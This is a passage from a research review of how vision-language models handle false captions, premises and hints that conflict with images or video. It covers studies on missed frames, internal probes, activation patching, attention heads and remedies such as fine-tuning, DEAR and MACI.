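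The study covered five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three of them trained to reason about video. A language model sorted each continuation by how it dealt with the error. In 50% to 93% of continuations, depending on the model, the step and the kind of error, the tested model accepted the false statement or invented details to justify it. In most of the others, it reached the right conclusion without mentioning the error. No model openly corrected the error in more than 7% of cases.

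False objects were the most harmful errors, and errors in the first step generally did more harm than errors in the third. LongVILA-R1-7B answered 41% of questions correctly after a false object in the first step and 71% after one in the third. Zhu, Liang and colleagues attribute this difference to the true statements the model has already written by the third step. If so, the model is checking the error against its own text rather than the video. But a later error may also do less harm because less reasoning follows it.

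A false statement in the reasoning did not always spoil the answer. When the error was an object in the first step, 92% of Keye-1.5-8B's continuations accepted it, yet its accuracy was 50%, so at least 42 of its 100 answers must have been right despite the faulty reasoning. (The paper mentions both a majority vote over three attempts and a "pass@3" setting, which often means that one success in three is enough, so the accuracy figures may be generous.)

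This experiment did not test a neutral insertion, so it cannot show how much damage comes simply from tampering with the reasoning. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) include that control in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, a larger test with still images. They began the reasoning of ten open models with one sentence that was false, true or a neutral remark about examining the image carefully. They counted only questions that a model got right both with no added sentence and with the true one.

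On photographs of everyday scenes, the models still answered 94.3% of these questions correctly after the neutral sentence, but only 49.8% after the false one. In 46.0% of cases, they gave the answer the false sentence implied. Weak perception doesn't explain this, because even on questions a model had originally answered with probability above 99%, it recovered from the false sentence only 47.5% of the time.

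The models did much better when Lyu and colleagues replaced each photograph with a written description that contained the true fact. The average recovery rate rose to 86%, and nine of the ten models improved, with Qwen3.5-9B going from 40% to 95%. The same model can therefore reject the same false thought when the correction is in text, so the failures with photographs are not only due to a tendency to stick to its own reasoning. Recovery from images was also higher for charts (69.1%) and pages of mathematics (77.6%), where a false number often clashes with other printed numbers, whereas a wrong colour in a photograph is usually as plausible as the right one.

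Model size helped somewhat when the false sentence was in the model's own reasoning. On photographs, Qwen3.5-9B recovered 39.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-35B 54.0%, although both changed to the trap answer at almost the same rate in *VisualTrust*. Models that accepted the false sentence in their reasoning almost never questioned it, whereas models in *VisualTrust* mentioned a conflict in nearly half of the traces where their answers flipped. Models may be more likely to question a caption, which comes from someone else, than a sentence they appear to have written themselves. But the traces in *VisualTrust* came from closed models, which could also explain the difference.

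In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied five open models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards right answers. False captions and false opening thoughts both substantially lowered these models' accuracy on questions about images. Closed models had the same weakness but resisted better, and they often acknowledged that the context was misleading.

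Reasoning seems to have contributed little to the open models' accuracy, even on unaltered questions. When the researchers suppressed it on five sets of these questions, accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +6.2 points, rising in about half of the comparisons. Adding a phrase such as "but I could be wrong" to a false caption recovered some of the lost accuracy, but adding the same kind of phrase to a true caption lowered accuracy. In both cases, the models responded to how confident the text sounded when they could have used the picture.

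The open models that best resisted false statements at the start of their reasoning also contradicted that reasoning most often in their final answers. Keye, too, gave correct answers after faulty reasoning. Together, these results suggest that some models resist a false statement by ignoring what they have written.

A clearer test of reasoning would run one model on the *VisualTrust* videos with reasoning off, then at low and high effort. If more reasoning lowered the trap-flip rate while accuracy stayed near 98% when the claims were accurate, the model would be getting better at judging the claims. If the benefit of accurate claims also shrank, the model might only be giving less weight to on-screen text.

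## Does the model miss the evidence or give it up?

Gemini 3.5 Flash apparently read the word on the revolving door, because it wrote the correct word in its explanation before answering with the caption's word. Most flips include no such evidence. The model may never have received the visual information, because no frame showed it or the image encoder didn't pick it up, or it may have received the information and followed the text anyway.

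A model can favor the text over the image only if it extracted the relevant fact from the image. If it didn't, the text is its only evidence, and following the text may be the most sensible response. In that case, neither a better rule for choosing between sources nor more weight on the image would correct the answer.

### When no frame shows the event

Frame sampling can leave out a brief event. In *Caved or Convinced*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how models then respond to a user's claim about which of two actions came first. They built 500 videos by inserting two short clips of different activities into unrelated background footage, and made a twin of each with the clips swapped. If the clips show archery and juggling, for example, the same claim that archery came first is true of one video and false of its twin.

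The researchers also controlled whether the model received the evidence. By shifting the moments at which the software took its frames, they could catch both events or miss both with the same number of frames. Evenly spaced frames can miss an event only if this ratio is below one:

- coverage ratio = length of the event / time between frames

If an event lasts three seconds and frames are eight seconds apart, the ratio of event length to frame spacing is 0.375. This is also the probability that a frame shows the event when sampling starts at a random moment.

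Cao and colleagues describe a model's response with three quantities:

- C = share of true claims that the model accepts
- S = share of false claims that the model accepts
- J = C − S

J is 1 for a model that accepts every true claim and no false ones, and 0 for a model that accepts true and false claims equally often.

When the frames miss both events, J must be zero. The model's input x consists of the frames, the question and the claim. Both twins have the same question and claim, and if the frames show only background, both have the same frames too. The model therefore accepts the claim with the same probability, a(x), whether the claim is true or false. Averaging over all pairs gives C = S, so J = 0.

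This holds for any model, however capable, so the zeros that Cao and colleagues report for missed events aren't specific to their nine models. It also means that training a model to distrust users can't help when it has missed the event, because it would reject true claims exactly as often as false ones.

The proof requires both events to be missing. The paper says it holds when "at least one" is missing, but the twins look different if either event is visible. LLaVA-OneVision put the two events in the right order about 75% of the time when it received only the earlier one, and about 28% of the time when it received only the later one. Cao and colleagues attribute this difference to the event's position among the frames, but a model that used position well would succeed in both cases. It seems more likely that the model tends to name whichever event is visible as the first.

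### When the frames contain the evidence

The more informative results come from frames that caught both events. Without a claim from the user, five of the nine open models gave the right order 73% to 83% of the time, while the other four were close to the 50% expected from guessing. These are the results for the five, and for one of the models that guessed, Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Model | Right order, no claim | Accepts true claim (C) | Accepts false claim (S) | J | Accepts claim when frames show neither event |
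|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 76% | 98% | 93% | 0.05 | 94% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 78% | 99% | 95% | 0.05 | 98% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76% | 77% | 26% | 0.51 | 62% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73% | 95% | 82% | 0.12 | 92% |
| Molmo2-8B | 83% | 99% | 87% | 0.12 | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51% | 97% | 97% | 0.00 | 97% |

Four of the five models that could read the order still accepted the false claim at least 82% of the time. If their accuracy without a claim was the same on both twins, the false claim must have flipped at least 75% to 94% of their right answers, depending on the model. Missing evidence can't explain those flips, because the frames showed both events and the models could read their order.

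Not every model deferred this way. InternVL3-8B was no better at reading the order than most of the others, but the user's claim barely reduced its ability to tell the two orders apart. The last column of the table suggests why. The four deferential models accepted at least 92% of claims without evidence, and adding the evidence lowered their acceptance of false claims by at most ten points. InternVL3-8B accepted fewer claims without evidence, and the evidence lowered its acceptance of false claims by 36 points.

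Reading the order better did little to reduce InternVL3.5's deference. When the researchers gave the model the time of each frame, its accuracy without a claim rose from 73% to about 87%, but its J rose only from 0.12 to 0.17.

A model can also receive a frame and fail to extract what it shows. Qwen3-VL-8B guessed at the order of events even when both were in its frames. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 76% to about 53% when the researchers lengthened the videos and raised the number of frames from 16 to 24, which made the event frames a smaller part of the input. Checking the frames can therefore prove that evidence was missing, but it can't prove that the model could use the evidence it received.

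These videos are artificial, the models are small, and the false claim comes from a user. Missing frames are less likely to explain the flipped answers in *VisualTrust*, since the models had answered those questions correctly without the caption.

### Reversing the frames

A model may lean towards one order before it receives any evidence, so a confident answer doesn't show that the frames support it. Cao and colleagues designed a reversal test to cancel this leaning. The model answers without the user's claim, once with the frames in their original order and once with them reversed. Let u be the probability it gives to "archery first" with the original order, and v the probability with the reversed order. The test averages the difference over several slightly different samples of frames:

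- R = average of (u − v)

If the model uses the order of the frames, reversing them might lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so R would be 0.8. If the model favours archery for some other reason, the probability might be 0.9 both times, and R would be zero. When R is at least 0.3 or at most −0.3, its sign gives the answer. Otherwise the software takes more frames and tries again, and gives no answer if R remains small.

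For the five models that could read the order, the test answered only 47% to 85% of the videos, but 92% to 100% of those answers were right. The test helped mainly by preventing wrong answers. When the same models had to answer every video from 32 frames, they were wrong on 22% to 49% of them. With the test, wrong answers fell to about 4% of all videos or fewer. The share of videos answered correctly hardly changed for four of these models and fell for LLaVA-OneVision. For the four models that couldn't read the order, the test gave no answer on at least 87% of the videos.

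The test leaves out the claim so that the model has nothing to defer to, which means it can't show whether the model would have kept its answer under pressure. It also works only for questions whose answer changes predictably when the frames are reversed, such as which of two events came first, and not for questions like the colour of a car.

### Describing the image before reading the text

With a single image, sampling can't be the problem, but false text might interfere with how the model interprets the picture. Lai and Huang (2026) tested this in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* by varying when the model received the text. Their hardest cases are 499 AI-generated pictures of odd scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave, each paired with a false sentence describing a more normal scene.

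In the joint condition, the model receives the picture, the question and the false sentence together, and the prompt tells it to prefer the picture if they conflict. The two-step method calls the same model twice:

1. The first call receives the picture and the question, but not the sentence. It writes a description and rates its confidence from 0 to 1.
2. The second call receives the question, the sentence and the description, but not the picture. Its prompt tells it to trust a description with confidence above 0.7 if the sentence contradicts it, and to fall back on the sentence only if confidence is below 0.4 or the description reports that the evidence isn't visible.

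In a control condition, the first call also received the false sentence. These are the scores with false text, along with the scores for the picture and question alone:

| Model | No text | Joint | Two steps, text in both calls | Two steps, text only in second call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
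| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1's rise from 7.9% to 84.2% is weak evidence that the text had corrupted its reading of the picture, because the model reached 63.7% even when the first call included the false sentence. About 56 of the 76 points gained therefore came from the staging and its instructions, and about 20 from withholding the text. The 20-point estimate may be too high, because the first prompt in the control condition also included a statement that the text might contain important information. Withholding the text lowered Kimi-K2.5's score by about five points.

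Two calls are not enough by themselves. GPT-5.1 scored 11.8% when its only instruction for handling conflicts in the second call was to use its best judgement. It scored 73.5% in a single call with instructions to list the visual evidence, list the text's claims, state whether they conflicted, and then answer for the specific image. The false sentence was in the context throughout that call. So in at least 65 of every 100 cases, GPT-5.1 failed under the joint prompt but could answer correctly from the picture with the false text present.

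The wording of the questions also lowered the scores. Many ask what is usual, such as which food people usually heat in a microwave, but the official answer is what the picture shows, which here is ice cream. A model that replies "leftovers" is marked wrong even though it answered the question as written. This probably explains much of GPT-5.1's low score of 26.3% without any text. It may also explain why the other five models did better with a false sentence than without one, since only the joint prompt told them to prioritize the picture. The second call's prompt went further and told the model to answer based on this image instead of what is typical.

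True sentences lowered GPT-5.1's score on the odd pictures from 26.3% to 17.8%. This is further evidence that the model wasn't just missing the visual fact, because if it had failed to recognise the ice cream, a sentence naming it should have helped.

Ordinary photographs give a cleaner measure of the harm from false text, because the picture and common sense support the same answer and the false text contradicts both. On 499 such photographs, a false sentence lowered GPT-5.1's score from 64.0% to 39.1%.

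The result also depends on which model wrote the false text. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original version. When GPT-4o rewrote it for 100 of the odd pictures, the two-step method raised GPT-5.1's score from 68.0% in the joint condition to 85.0%. The other three models tested on these 100 cases scored higher in the joint condition than with two steps. Lai and Huang had a person check samples of the automatic scoring, but nobody separately checked whether the official answers matched the pictures.

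The two-step method provides good evidence that GPT-5.1 can extract the visual fact. The second call never receives the picture, and the false sentence supports a different answer, so the description must usually have contained the fact for that call to be right 84% of the time. But the model wrote the description in a separate call, without the false text. Its success there doesn't show whether the fact was available in the joint run that produced the wrong answer.

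### Looking for the fact inside the model

If a model's weights are public, researchers can examine a run that produced a wrong answer. A language model passes its row of vectors through a few dozen layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which each compute their own attention weights. After the last layer, the vector at the last position determines the next token.

In a model like LLaVA, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a false caption that follows the picture leaves the vectors at the picture's positions unchanged. The caption can affect only what later positions take from the picture.

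To test whether these vectors contain a fact, researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the fact from them. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on pictures with contradictory captions, such as a dog captioned "A photo of a cat". They asked the models either what was in the picture or what the caption said. On photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, probes recovered both the pictured object and the captioned one with high accuracy after the early layers, whichever the question asked about. Another probe could detect whether the picture and caption matched.

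Whether the caption or the picture caused the mistakes depended on the model. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost more accuracy when asked about the caption than when asked about the picture, the opposite of what a preference for text would produce. Qwen2.5-VL named the pictured object 91.7% of the time on Pascal VOC but 34.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures. When it failed, it usually named the object in the caption.

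To see whether the picture or the caption dominated, Hua and colleagues clustered the models' internal vectors without using the labels, then measured whether examples in the same cluster shared a pictured object or a captioned one. Across models and datasets, the more closely the clusters matched the source the question asked about, relative to the other source, the more accurate the answers were, with a correlation of 0.94. When Qwen2.5-VL failed on CIFAR-100, a related dataset, its vectors clustered by caption even when the question was about the picture. The vectors can therefore contain the information the question asks for but represent it much less prominently than the conflicting information.

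In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) compared right and wrong answers more directly, though without false text. They gave ten models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and separated the cases in which a model preferred the correct answer, "blue", from those in which it preferred "yellow". For each case, they measured how much the model's internal vectors changed when a normal yellow banana replaced the blue one. If poor perception caused the wrong answers, the vectors should have changed less in the "yellow" cases.

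In most models, the change was about the same size for right and wrong answers. The sizes differed by a statistically significant amount in four of the ten models, but in three of those the change was larger for wrong answers. Probes also recovered the colour almost equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. The models had therefore encoded the difference between the bananas even when they answered "yellow".

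The paper also reports that the difference between the two answers' final scores predicts success much better than the strength of the visual information does. This is expected, since those scores determine the answer.

A probe shows that a separate classifier can extract a fact from the model's vectors, but the model may not use that fact.

### Changing one part of the computation

Activation patching tests whether the information affects the answer. Researchers run a model on two inputs that lead to different answers and save its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. They then repeat the first run, but replace one activation with its counterpart from the second. If this moves the answer towards that of the second run, the activation carries information that the model uses to answer.

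Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, measure the effect with a restoration score, where Δ is the difference between the raw scores of two competing answers:

- restoration = (Δ after patching − Δ in the first run) / (Δ in the second run − Δ in the first run)

If Δ is −2 in the first run, 4 in the second and 1 after patching, the restoration is 3/6, or 0.5. Patching shows that an activation is enough to move the answer. To learn whether the model needs a component, researchers use ablation, which means switching the component off, often by setting its output to zero.

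Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched activations from a run with a picture of a yellow banana into a run with a picture of a blue one. Replacing the activations at every position in one layer switched 60% to 84% of all answers from the pictured colour to the usual one in the nine models they patched. Replacing only those at the picture's positions had most of this effect, while replacing only those at the text's positions had almost none. The colour that determined the answer was therefore still in the vectors for the picture.

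However, this experiment turned right answers into wrong ones by giving the model information from a different picture. It shows that the models used the colour when they answered correctly. The evidence that the colour was present when they answered wrongly comes from the probes and the comparison of vectors.

Patching results also depend on where researchers patch. In the banana experiment, replacing the last position alone changed at most 1% of answers, whereas Lietzow and colleagues found large effects at the last position in later layers. The two studies used different inputs, and the colour information may not yet have reached the last position at the earlier layer used in the banana experiment. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), which studied questions about spatial relations, found very small effects when it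 patched single heads in the image encoder. It cautions that the encoder matters more than these effects suggest, because patching whole layers gave a different result. When patching one head has no effect, the information may be spread over many heads.

Some designs make patching more difficult. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision feeds image features in through separate layers, so its main sequence has no image positions to replace. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) includes this model and several other designs in its study of conflicts between images and prior knowledge. It counts a conflict only if the model prefers the usual answer without an image, which confirms that the model had a prior answer for the image to override.

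Path patching is a narrower test. Changing an activation normally affects everything computed after it, but path patching limits the effect to a chosen route by holding other parts of the model at their original values. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) used a test of this kind on language models without images to trace how a persuasive passage supporting a wrong answer option changed the models' choice.

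In Llama-3, one attention head in layer 17 had a particularly large effect. It copies information from whichever answer option it attends to. Restoring only its attention weights from the run without persuasion raised the probability of the right answer by 42 points, compared with 47 points for restoring its full output. When the researchers patched earlier layers, holding the attention of this head and similar ones fixed suppressed the change in the answer. Persuasion therefore worked largely by redirecting these heads to a different option. The effect appeared in four families of models, but the study doesn't show whether false captions redirect attention away from a picture in the same way.

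### Heads that favour the picture or the text

Hua and colleagues also changed individual heads in one model, Qwen2.5-VL, by multiplying a head's output at the last position by 10 and leaving everything else unchanged. Amplifying one head shifted answers towards the picture, amplifying another shifted them towards the caption, and amplifying a third, which they call a router head, shifted them towards whichever source the question asked about.

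On CIFAR-10, strengthening the picture head raised the share of correctly named pictures from 34.5% to 47.5%, and strengthening the router head raised it to 44.5%. Strengthening the caption head lowered it to 24.8%. Since the inputs stayed the same, the picture's content was probably available in at least some of the cases the model had got wrong. In the other cases, the content may have been missing, or strengthening one head may not have been enough to make the model use it. Multiplying an output by 10 also puts the model in a state it may never reach in normal use.

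Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on false text in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*. They asked five models questions with a false premise, such as the presence of an object that was not in the picture. For each attention head, they replaced the activation with the one from a neutral question about the same picture. They call this path patching, but most studies call it activation patching, since the change can affect everything that follows. If the replacement made the false answer less likely, the head had been promoting that answer, and if it made the answer more likely, the head had been suppressing it.

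The heads that pushed towards the premise had about 1.5 times as much total effect as those that resisted, and their effect was spread over more heads. The researchers then switched off the 30 to 64 heads that pushed hardest, depending on the model. These are the results on questions about objects:

| Model | Right with neutral question | Follows false premise | Follows it with these heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
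| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.2% | 28.8% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.7% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 71.9% | 44.4% | 22.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.5% | 69.0% | 42.9% |
| LLaVA-7B | 63.4% | 86.4% | 66.1% |

Switching off the same number of random heads had little effect, and switching off the resisting heads made the models follow the premise more often. This is causal evidence in all five models that particular heads help push answers toward the false text. These heads also influenced answers when the false premise concerned attributes or relations. The MACI method suppresses them when it detects a conflict.

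Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the models had the right visual fact and gave it up. The two right-hand columns record only whether an answer followed the false premise, so an answer that avoided the premise could still be wrong about the picture. The models also failed on 22% to 37% of the neutral questions, so in some cases they may have followed the false premise because they couldn't answer from the picture anyway.

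Barua and colleagues found a similar gap between image and text in their four models. With undamaged inputs, the models favoured the official visual answer in 69% to 91% of cases when given only the image, depending on the model and dataset, and the intended text answer in 92% to 96% when given only the text. Some of their images may have been ambiguous, but it isn't safe to assume that a model has read a picture correctly because a person would.

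When a picture conflicts with what a model learned in training, rather than with false text, the model often follows the picture. Lietzow and colleagues showed five models, with 3 to 10 billion parameters, pictures of objects in normal and wrong colours and asked what colour each object usually is. The models gave the usual colour for 92% to 96% of the normal pictures, but for only 18% to 56% of the recoloured ones.

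The researchers then looked at cases in which a model could correctly give either the pictured colour or the usual colour, depending on the question. They switched off a small group of heads that helped the model answer from knowledge. This changed between 68% and 96% of answers about the usual colour, but at most 7.5% of answers about the pictured colour. They conclude that these models follow the picture by default and need a few specific heads to override it.

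Part of that effect may come from how the heads process the question, since the researchers identified them by changing the question and keeping the picture fixed. When they instead identified heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed, switching those heads off changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the pictured colour. The picture was still the more robust source, but the difference was smaller in some models.

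In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that they could shift answers toward either the picture or common knowledge. They gave LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B unfinished sentences with pictures that contradicted common knowledge, such as "The wolf is howling at the" with a wolf howling at the sun. They then adjusted the attention of 20 heads that favoured the picture and 20 that favoured common knowledge. In LLaVA-NeXT, this could raise the share of common-knowledge completions from 27% to 74% or lower it to 16%. Adjusting 100 random heads had little effect.

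In a separate test, reducing the picture heads' attention to the image did not change either model's accuracy on POPE, although removing the image reduced accuracy to chance. These heads therefore seem to matter mainly when the image conflicts with the model's prior knowledge, and less for processing images in general.

A large effect on the answer isn't enough to show how a model usually responds to misleading context. False captions, false premises and unusual colours create different conflicts, and researchers have not shown that the same heads determine the answer in all of them. Most of the head studies used models with at most 12 billion parameters. These studies can't explain why GPT-5.1 or Gemini changed an answer, because outsiders can't patch those models.

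### Testing the run that went wrong

A stronger test would start with questions that an open model answers correctly from the picture alone but gets wrong when a false caption is added. Researchers would keep the picture and caption and change only a few attention heads, chosen using other examples. If the model then returned to its original answer, it probably still had the visual fact when it answered incorrectly.

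The test would need a second picture in which the caption is true. Suppose the caption describes a bus as red, but the bus is blue in the first picture and red in the second. If changing the heads restores "blue" for the first picture and leaves "red" for the second, the answer must depend on what the picture shows. If the model answers "blue" both times, changing the heads has pushed it towards "blue" without recovering any evidence.

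With video, researchers would first have to confirm that the sampled frames show the event. The share of flipped answers that the intervention reversed would then be a minimum estimate of how often the model had encoded the fact but answered against it. The remaining flips would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have encoded the fact or the researchers might have changed the wrong attention heads.

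## Which remedies work, and what they cost

Research into why false text misleads models has already produced one possible remedy, switching off a few attention heads, which restores some of the correct answers. Other remedies range from a one-sentence warning in the prompt to a system that blacks out part of a video. Each remedy also tests the explanation behind it. If models favor text just because it is text, increasing the image's influence should help. If they lack a rule for choosing between sources, training should be able to teach them one. If they misapply a useful habit, a good remedy should make them reject false context but still accept true context, so it has to be tested with both.

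### Warnings and instructions

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model that the text may be wrong. Dang and colleagues tried this with eleven open models on the Multimodal Uncertainty Benchmark. With a plain warning, explicit hints such as "The true answer is B" still flipped 69% of right answers. Without a warning, the open models had averaged about 70% over the benchmark's three tiers. Adding examples of misleading hints to the warning lowered the rate only to about 67%. (The paper gives an average of 78% for one of these versions, but its figures for the individual models average 67%.)

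With implicit remarks, like the one about rare blue buses, the flip rate under the plain warning was 67%. The best comparison is probably the 66% for a single remark on the high tier, because the individual models' rates in the two tests are very similar. If that comparison is right, the warning had no effect.

A prompt to think step by step and give an answer relevant to the image did worse, with a flip rate of 88% for explicit hints. The prompt did not mention misleading text.

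A model warned that the text might be wrong still has to work out when it is. Telling it to trust the image whenever the two conflict removes that step and can help more, as it did for GPT-5.5 when chest X-rays came with misleading notes. But a model following that rule would also discard a truthful note whenever it had misread the image.

Instructions can also backfire. Lee, Yoon and Kim gave two models a text passage and a pictured passage that supported different false answers, and asked them to consider textual and visual evidence jointly. Without that instruction, GPT-5.4 had almost no preference when the picture came first (a gap of +1.80, where positive values favour the picture). With the instruction, the gap rose to +71.26. When the text came first, the instruction raised the gap from +63.37 to +80.49.

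### Fine-tuning on misleading hints

Training worked far better than warnings, at least against the kinds of hint it covered. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned twelve open models on 1,000 questions with explicit hints and 1,000 with implicit remarks, none of them from the benchmark. The average flip rate fell to 6.97% for explicit hints and 32.77% for implicit remarks. The training did not reduce average accuracy on two general benchmarks, which rose by one or two points.

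To learn whether the models had become better at weighing evidence, we also need their response to true hints. These are averages over the three tiers:

| Effect of the added text | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False explicit hint flips a right answer | 70% | 7% |
| True explicit hint corrects a wrong answer | 79% | 10% |
| False implicit remarks flip a right answer | 83% | 33% |
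| True implicit remarks correct a wrong answer | 86% | 61% |

After training, the models rarely responded to an explicit hint, whether it was true or false. They seem to have learned to ignore a type of phrase rather than to judge better whether a hint is true. Ignoring it may still be sensible when the hint is a bare assertion from an unknown source.

The results for implicit remarks are more hopeful. Before training, true and false remarks changed the model's answers about equally often. After training, true remarks changed them almost twice as often as false ones. However, the true remarks accompanied questions the model had got wrong, where it was probably less certain and so more easily swayed by any remark. A fairer test would use true and false remarks on the same questions.

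The protection carried over to new images but much less to new forms of hint or answer. On SEED-Bench, which supplied none of the benchmark's questions, explicit hints flipped 52% of right answers before training and 7% after. But when the researchers trained models only on explicit hints, implicit remarks still flipped 58% to 69% of right answers, depending on the tier. The models had also trained on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. When they had to answer in their own words, explicit hints still flipped 65% of right answers and implicit remarks 58%, down from 92% for both. (The open-ended test used only 200 questions, and many of the rates for single models appear to rest on a handful of right answers.)

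Questions that require specialist knowledge remained the most vulnerable. Training a model to distrust misleading remarks doesn't teach it the specialist knowledge needed to refute them. After training, implicit remarks flipped 57% of right answers to these questions, compared with 27% for questions about what the picture shows.

### Training a model to choose between sources

Models that lack a stable rule for choosing between sources might learn one from training on examples where sources conflict. Lee, Yoon and Kim tried supervised fine-tuning, preference training and steering on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose preference reversed when the order of the passages did. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers. Preference training shows it pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Steering shifts the model's internal activations in a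 chosen direction while it writes, without changing its weights. Here, the direction was towards following the text.

These are the gaps on ConflictQA before and after each remedy, with the balancing instruction for comparison:

| Remedy | Picture then text | Text then picture |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use both sources | −68.97 → −17.54 | +73.82 → +45.69 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −68.97 → −67.07 | +73.82 → +52.04 |
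| Preference training | −68.89 → −88.08 | +68.47 → +65.57 |
| Steering, strongest setting | −38.64 → −86.96 | +77.77 → +60.00 |

Preference training and steering both pushed the model towards text, which reduced one gap and increased the other. They changed the model's preference without making that preference more stable. Fine-tuning reduced both gaps, but barely when the text came last.

Lee, Yoon and Kim conclude that fine-tuning was the most effective method and that prompting isn't sufficient. For this model, though, the instruction brought both gaps closer to zero than fine-tuning did. Their evidence against prompting comes from GPT-5.4, which they could not fine-tune for comparison because its weights are not public.

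A model can also have a gap of zero without answering correctly, because both passages in this test are false and a model that follows each one half the time would score zero. A test with one passage at a time gives better evidence, and there the fine-tuned model followed misleading pictured passages less often and reliable ones slightly more often. The researchers trained the model on data from NQ-Swap and a set of mismatched images and descriptions, so the improvement carried over to a dataset outside the training data.

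### Removing the less credible evidence

DEAR, an agent that Zhu, Xu and colleagues built after testing models on *VisualTrust*, changes the video instead of the model. It uses the same model in up to three separate calls:

1. A checker receives the video and the question, but no answer options or earlier answer. It reports any conflicting accounts of the fact in question and where they appear. If it finds no conflict, the process skips to the third step with the original video.
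2. A selector receives the video, the question, the options and the report. It judges which account is less relevant or credible, with no fixed preference for pictures or text, and chooses what to withhold. Software then blacks out that part of the picture or removes the soundtrack, without changing the length of the video. The selector can also choose to withhold nothing.
3. A reader answers the question from the resulting video in a fresh session. It receives a neutral notice of what is unavailable, but not the report or the selector's reasons.

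The researchers compared DEAR with the ordinary benchmark prompt and with self-review, in which a model checks its own answer in the same session. They used 500 videos, each with no claim, an accurate claim and a misleading claim on screen:

| Model | Method | Accuracy, no claim | Accuracy, accurate claim | Accuracy, misleading claim | Trap answers, misleading claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Ordinary prompt | 89.4% | 96.6% | 49.4% | 47.6% |
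| Qwen3.5-Plus | Self-review | 90.0% | 97.0% | 54.6% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | DEAR | 90.4% | 98.0% | 85.2% | 11.6% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | Ordinary prompt | 91.0% | 98.0% | 47.2% | 50.8% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | Self-review | 92.2% | 98.4% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | DEAR | 94.4% | 98.0% | 82.4% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Ordinary prompt | 92.2% | 97.6% | 64.0% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Self-review | 90.6% | 96.6% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
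| Gemini 3.5 Flash | DEAR | 93.2% | 98.2% | 81.8% | 12.8% |

The last column is a share of all the videos, including those the model would have got wrong anyway. In the full benchmark, these models chose the trap answer about 4% or 5% of the time even without a misleading claim, so the claims probably account for only 7 to 11 percentage points of what remains under DEAR.

Accuracy stayed at about 98% when the on-screen claims were true, so DEAR did not succeed by rejecting all on-screen text. When asked which account was more credible, the models usually judged well enough to remove the false caption, although they followed the same kind of caption in a third to a half of cases when they simply answered the question. This suggests that models don't have to trust text, and that they can judge credibility better than they ordinarily do.

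It is less clear whether the caption has to be removed. When the researchers had Qwen3.5-Plus check for conflicts but gave the reader the original video, accuracy with misleading claims fell to 52.4%. This is unsurprising, since the reader saw the false caption without a report about it. A more useful comparison would give the reader the original video and the selector's verdict. A reader given the blacked-out video and the report scored 76.4%, almost nine points lower than one given only the blacked-out video, so the report reduced accuracy somewhat even with the caption gone.

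Lai and Huang's two-step method also keeps false text away from the model call that reads the picture, but DEAR withholds something only after it finds a conflict. DEAR needs two model calls per question when it withholds nothing and three when it withholds something, plus software to find and mask the text.

The researchers tested DEAR only on their own benchmark, where the recorded scene always contains the right answer and the questions rule out the caption as a source. They did not test it on cases where the text is right and the picture misleads, such as an X-ray from the wrong patient. DEAR would also help little if the sampled frames missed the event, because the checker would have nothing to compare with the caption.

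### Suppressing attention heads

MACI, the method of Jiang and colleagues, works inside the model. It uses the two groups of attention heads that they had identified, those that push answers towards a false premise and those that resist it. Before the model writes its answer, MACI averages the outputs of the resisting heads at the last position into one vector, h. A small trained classifier then estimates the probability of a conflict:

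- p = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If p reaches a chosen threshold, MACI zeroes the outputs of the heads that push towards the premise. Otherwise the model runs normally. Given one question with a conflict and one without, the classifier gives the one with the conflict the higher p 89% to 95% of the time, depending on the model.

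These are the results on the benchmark from which the researchers selected the heads, and on a second benchmark that they did not use for tuning:

| Model | Follows false premise | Right with neutral question | Follows false premise, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% → 24.1% | 78.2% → 77.7% | 64.0% → 53.8% |
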